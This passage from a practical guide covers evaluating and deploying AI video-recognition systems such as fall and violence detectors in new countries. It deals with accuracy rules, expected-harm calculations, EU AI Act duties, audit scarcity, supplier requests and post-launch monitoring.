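| An action is missing from the dataset | New class, then fine-tuning | Labelled clips of that action | Weighting can't help |
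| Unfamiliar settings or objects | Sound, CIR or generated video; then fine-tuning | None at first, then labelled clips | Small gains without local video |
| A different way of performing the action | Fine-tuning | Labelled clips from local people | Generated behaviour is often wrong |
| Poor recording quality | Blurring and compressing the training clips to match | A few unlabelled clips | Can't restore lost detail |
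| Wrong labels or unsuitable classes | Relabelling or merging classes | Local annotators | More clips with the same labels repeat the error |
| Skin tone, gender or age used as a clue | Training clips that vary appearance independently of the action | None | Generated people may be stereotyped |
| Missing cultural knowledge in a video-language model | Naming the country, then adding reference text | None, or a few examples | Little help if the model looks at the wrong object |
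| Local rules, such as bus lanes | Simulation, then fine-tuning | The rules themselves and labelled local video | Rules can differ between cities |

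## Deciding whether to use a model in a new country

A hospital in Nairobi that has tested a fall detector on its own wards still has to decide whether to buy it. It could require a minimum accuracy in every region, set a maximum gap between regions, or limit the expected harm. These rules can lead to different decisions from the same test results.

### Minimum accuracy and maximum gap

A minimum is the easiest rule to apply, and it protects small regions because good results elsewhere can't make up for bad ones there. The buyer should compare the minimum with the lower end of the confidence interval. If a detector gets 122 of 150 local clips right, it scores 81%, but the interval starts at 74%, so it hasn't yet met a minimum of 80%. Choosing the minimum is difficult because 80% accuracy might be plenty for sorting a video library but far too low for a fall alarm.

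Limiting the gap in accuracy between countries can favour the worse model. Suppose model X scores 92% in Germany and 81% in Kenya, while model Y scores 80% and 78%. Under a five-point limit, X fails and Y passes, although X is more accurate in both countries. A supplier could also meet the limit by making its model worse in Germany. For the hospital in Nairobi, the German score is useful mainly as a sign that the vendor's published figures don't apply locally. A limit makes more sense when one organisation serves both groups, such as a bank whose voice check exposes some customers to more fraud than others.

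*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes an audit that applied a gap rule to Robot Laura, a system that warns staff in Brazilian hospitals when a patient may be deteriorating. The auditors divided each group's result by a reference value and looked for ratios outside the range 0.8 to 1.25. Among patients aged 18 to 39, the system's high-risk predictions were right for 67.9% of the men it flagged and 39.3% of the women. The ratios were 1.35 for men and 0.78 for women, so both groups fell outside the range, even though the men's result was better than the reference value. Some of the difference may come from death rates rather than from the model. Across all the hospital records, 17.4% of the men and 12.3% of the women died, and predictions of death are right more often in a group where more people die.

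### A camera system that flags violence

The third rule counts errors and weights each kind by how serious it is. It needs more information than the other two, but it can distinguish between cases that they treat as equal.

The figures in this example are illustrative. A vendor sells a system that checks one-minute clips from security cameras and alerts a guard when it detects violence. The vendor tests it in three countries, each time on 1,000 violent clips and 1,000 ordinary ones. In the vendor's home country, it catches 90% of the violent clips and wrongly flags 2% of the ordinary ones, for an accuracy of 94%. Its accuracy is 90% in both country B and country C, but it misses more violence in B and raises more false alarms in C. The extra false alarms may come from mistaking a boisterous local greeting for a fight.

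Each country then installs the system at a railway station, where about five cameras produce 200,000 clips a month. Only 20 of the clips, or one in 10,000, show violence.

| Country | Test accuracy | False alarms in the test | Violent clips caught at the station | False alarms at the station per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 94% | 20 | 18 of 20 | 4,000 |
| B | 90% | 20 | 16 of 20 | 4,000 |
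| C | 90% | 100 | 18 of 20 | 20,000 |

Countries B and C have the same four-point gap, but it leads to one or two more missed fights a month in B and 16,000 more false alarms a month in C. In the test, C had only 80 more false alarms than the home country, because half of the clips were violent. If a guard needs 30 seconds to check each alarm, checking C's alarms takes 167 hours a month, about one full-time job, compared with 33 hours in each of the other two countries.

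The rarity of violence matters as much as the error rates. At C's station, about one alarm in 1,100 is real. With the same error rates, about one alarm in 12 would be real at a place where one clip in 100 showed violence. Accuracy measured at the station would not help the buyer, because a system that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate there.

A minimum accuracy of 92% rejects the system in both B and C, and a maximum gap of five points accepts it in both. To apply the harm rule, let M be the number of missed fights, F the number of false alarms, and c_M and c_F the cost of one of each. The expected harm is

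M × c_M + F × c_F.

Few buyers could put a value on a missed fight, but they can work out a break-even point. If nobody watches the cameras now, the system reduces harm when c_M / c_F is greater than the number of false alarms per fight caught, which is about 220 at home, 240 in B and 1,100 in C. If a guard spends 30 seconds on each alarm, the buyer has to decide whether catching one fight is worth about two hours of the guard's time in B, or nine hours in C. If police stopped and searched somebody after every alarm, they would search about 240 innocent people in B, or 1,100 in C, for each fight caught, and the system would be hard to defend even in its home country.

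The buyer in C could also try a higher alarm threshold, so the supplier should report both error rates at several thresholds.

A real system with the same problem uses records instead of video to predict which children in a Latin American country will enter a programme that separates them from their families. About three in 1,000 do. In their report on an audit of the system, Galdon Clavell and Magaard give its headline score as 0.94, which is the chance that it ranks a child who enters the programme above one who doesn't. At the threshold in use, it identified 73% of the children who entered. The system suggests alerts for the top 5% of scores. For every 1,000 children, that means 50 alerts, about two of which are for children who enter the programme. Some of the other 48 children may well need help for other reasons. A ranking score of this kind doesn't depend on how common the event is,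 although Galdon Clavell and Magaard say the event's rarity inflates the 0.94. A buyer therefore can't tell from the score how many alerts will be wrong.

A total for expected harm, like an average accuracy, can hide a region where the model does badly, so the buyer should calculate expected harm for each region and still require a minimum accuracy as a safeguard. A gap between regions is best treated as a reason to investigate.

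### The cost of refusing

Rejecting a model can also do harm, depending on what happens without it. In another invented example, a hospital has 30 falls a month, and its nurses reach 18 of the patients within ten minutes. A fall detector catches 85% of falls in the vendor's test but only 55% on the hospital's wards. If the nurses keep up their usual rounds and the detector catches 55% of the other 12 falls, help will arrive in time for about seven more patients a month, who would wait longer if the hospital rejected the detector.

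If the nurses stopped their rounds and responded only to alarms, the benefit would disappear, because they would reach 16 or 17 patients in time, fewer than before. With the accuracy in the vendor's test, they would still reach 25. Lower local accuracy is therefore most dangerous where staff treat the absence of an alarm as proof that nothing is wrong. The hospital can reduce that danger with rules about rounds as well as with a better model.

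It also matters who is harmed by a model's errors. The patients on the ward get both the benefits of the fall detector and the harm from its mistakes. With the violence detector, shopkeepers and passengers may benefit from a quicker response, while false alarms harm the people it wrongly flags. The case for accepting an imperfect model is weaker when those people have no say in whether it is bought.

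A buyer can run the system silently for the first month or two before choosing between full use and refusal. The system records alarms that nobody acts on, while staff work as before. This measures local error rates at the real frequency of events, which a balanced test can't do. A silent trial delays the benefits, so it is harder to justify when the present service is very poor and mistakes are easy to correct.

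### What the EU AI Act requires

Under Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, datasets for high-risk systems must take into account the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of use, to the extent that the system's purpose requires (European Commission, *Article 10*). Training, validation and testing data must also be relevant and "sufficiently representative". Suppliers need procedures covering where the data came from, which biases it might cause and which gaps it has. For a video model, "geographical" and "behavioural" seem to cover unfamiliar kitchens and local gestures.

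The article sets no minimum accuracy and no maximum gap, so a buyer still needs a decision rule. It also doesn't specify how far the duty extends to another company's pre-training on undisclosed video.

According to the European Commission's *Article 42* page, the law presumes that a system meets Article 10(4), which covers the setting of use, if its supplier trained and tested it on data reflecting that setting. The presumption doesn't cover the separate requirement that data be representative. It also doesn't mean that the system works well, because a model trained on local clips can still make many mistakes.

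These duties don't apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of 8 July 2026, postponed them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons. Under the amended *Article 113*, Article 10 applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include some biometric systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 42, which has applied since 2 August 2026 but has little practical effect until Article 10 applies.

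A supplier that follows an official EU standard is similarly presumed to comply. But by October 2026 the EU had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that the Parliament has since updated.

Whether a violence detector is high-risk depends on how it works. The European Commission's *Biometrics* page gives two examples of high-risk emotion recognition, a police body camera that flags an "aggressive posture" from gait, movement and faces, and a system that monitors a concert audience for an aggressive mood. Software that follows a suspect by clothing colour and body outline, without biometric features, is the page's example of a system outside the remote identification category. A system that recognised punches without using biometric data or inferring anger would probably not fall under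 the biometric categories either, though another part of the Act might cover it. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) notes that the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines on classification are not binding.

The Act also requires public authorities to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system, as the commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* explains. The Omnibus lets organisations that use high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Previously, only suppliers could do this.

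None of this directly protects a hospital in Nairobi, but the hospital can still ask a vendor that also sells in the EU for the documents the vendor prepares under Article 10.

In other countries, courts can restrict a system even if there is no AI law. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe how two civil-society groups brought a constitutional challenge against a face-recognition system in Buenos Aires that was supposed to search only for listed fugitives. Court-appointed experts found that the authorities had run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the list, and in 2022 a court ruled the system unconstitutional. That finding concerned misuse, so the case is not a precedent for requiring local training data.

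### Why so few audits exist

Buyers in many countries can't look up an independent audit of the system they are considering. Galdon Clavell and Magaard looked for published audits and assessments of deployed systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Their search covered both audits commissioned from outside auditors and audits that outsiders carried out independently. They found fewer than twenty in ten years, and no full audit from sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. In Latin America alone, researchers have documented 234 algorithms in the public sector.

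The number of audits depends on what qualifies as one. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe eight cases as audits, but two of those were never made public. Three others tested commercial face or speech services in India, not public systems in use. Few of the cases involve video, so a buyer of an action-recognition model has even less evidence to use.

They argue that the cause is a lack of funding, not skill, since expertise develops where somebody pays for it. Their evidence comes largely from their own work at Eticas, an auditing organisation that would benefit if funders required more audits. Eticas assessed 13 systems in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region with small teams and modest budgets, and found problems worth fixing in every one. To their knowledge, no major development funder requires independent evaluation as a condition of funding.

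This is good evidence that such work can be done cheaply, but money is not the only obstacle. Amnesty International could not complete an audit of a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana because it was refused access. The audit of the child-welfare system had funding and access, but its commissioners never released the report. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also say their audits are cheap because they have done several hundred, which suggests that experience is scarce too.

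Their recommendations address some of these obstacles. They want funders to pay for evaluation from the project's budget, measure effects on people as well as model scores, and build evaluation into their existing checks. They also want funders to secure the right to publish results before anyone knows what they are, and to spend on tools that work with any supplier's model. A hospital or city can put the same terms in a purchase contract. Publication matters most, because suppliers with poor results have a strong incentive to withhold them. New York City requires employers to publish yearly bias audits of hiring software, yet fewer than 5% did so, and those that did reported acceptable results.

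### What to ask a supplier for

A buyer has the most influence before signing, and should ask for:

- The sources of the training video, including pre-training, with each country's share and the signal used to estimate it. If the supplier doesn't know or won't say, local test results matter even more.
- The full class list, and where the annotators came from.
- Missed events and false alarms in the buyer's country, at the threshold the product will use, with the numbers of clips and of people filmed.
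- The groups and conditions missing from the training data. The child-welfare model scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month although its developers had left them out of both training and testing.
- Permission to test the product on local video, and to publish the results whatever they are.
- Notice of every update, time to repeat the test, and the right to keep the old version if the new one does worse.
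- A way to end the contract without penalty if local errors exceed an agreed limit.

A small buyer may not get all of this. Several hospitals could negotiate together and share the cost of one local test, which could then use more clips than any of them could collect alone.

### What to record after launch

A model that passes its first test can get worse when the footage or the software changes. The EU will require suppliers of high-risk systems to keep a monitoring plan, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance with a template, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The buyer also needs its own records, because only the buyer sees what happens after an alarm.

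| Record | How to collect it | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms by region and site | Guards or nurses mark each alarm as right or wrong | The rate passes the limit set before launch |
| Missed events by region and site | Match incident reports and medical records to the footage | Misses cluster in one place or group |
| Appeals and complaints | Log each one with its region and outcome | Many succeed, or one region has almost none |
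| Changes in footage | Track brightness, resolution, camera position and alarms per 1,000 clips | A sudden change, or a new season or festival |
| Software version and threshold | Rerun a fixed set of local clips after every update | Either error rate rises |

Missed events are the hardest to count. At the station in country C, about 180,000 clips a month raise no alarm, and two of them show violence. If staff reviewed 1,000 of these clips at random, they would have about a 1% chance of finding at least one of the two. Reports from the public, staff and hospitals are a better way to find missed events, and the buyer can also stage a few incidents with actors.

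The fixed set of clips helps to explain a rise in errors. If false alarms at the station increase but the model does as well as before on those clips, the footage has probably changed. If the model does worse on them, the update caused the increase.

Appeals undercount errors, and the undercount varies by region. Suppose the system causes 500 people to be wrongly stopped in the capital and another 500 in a rural district. If 10% appeal in the capital and 1% in the rural district, the records will show 50 appeals from the capital and five from the district. A low count may mean only that people don't know they can appeal, or can't afford to travel to do so.

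The system can also skew the records. If guards go where the alarms are, they will see and report more fights there, and if the supplier retrains the model on those reports, the model will become more likely to flag violence in the same places. Galdon Clavell and Magaard suspected such a loop in the child-welfare system, where children were almost nine times as likely to get a high-risk prediction if a relative had passed through the protection agency. The buyer can check for a loop by sending guards to a few randomly chosen places each week, whatever the alarms show, and comparing what they find.
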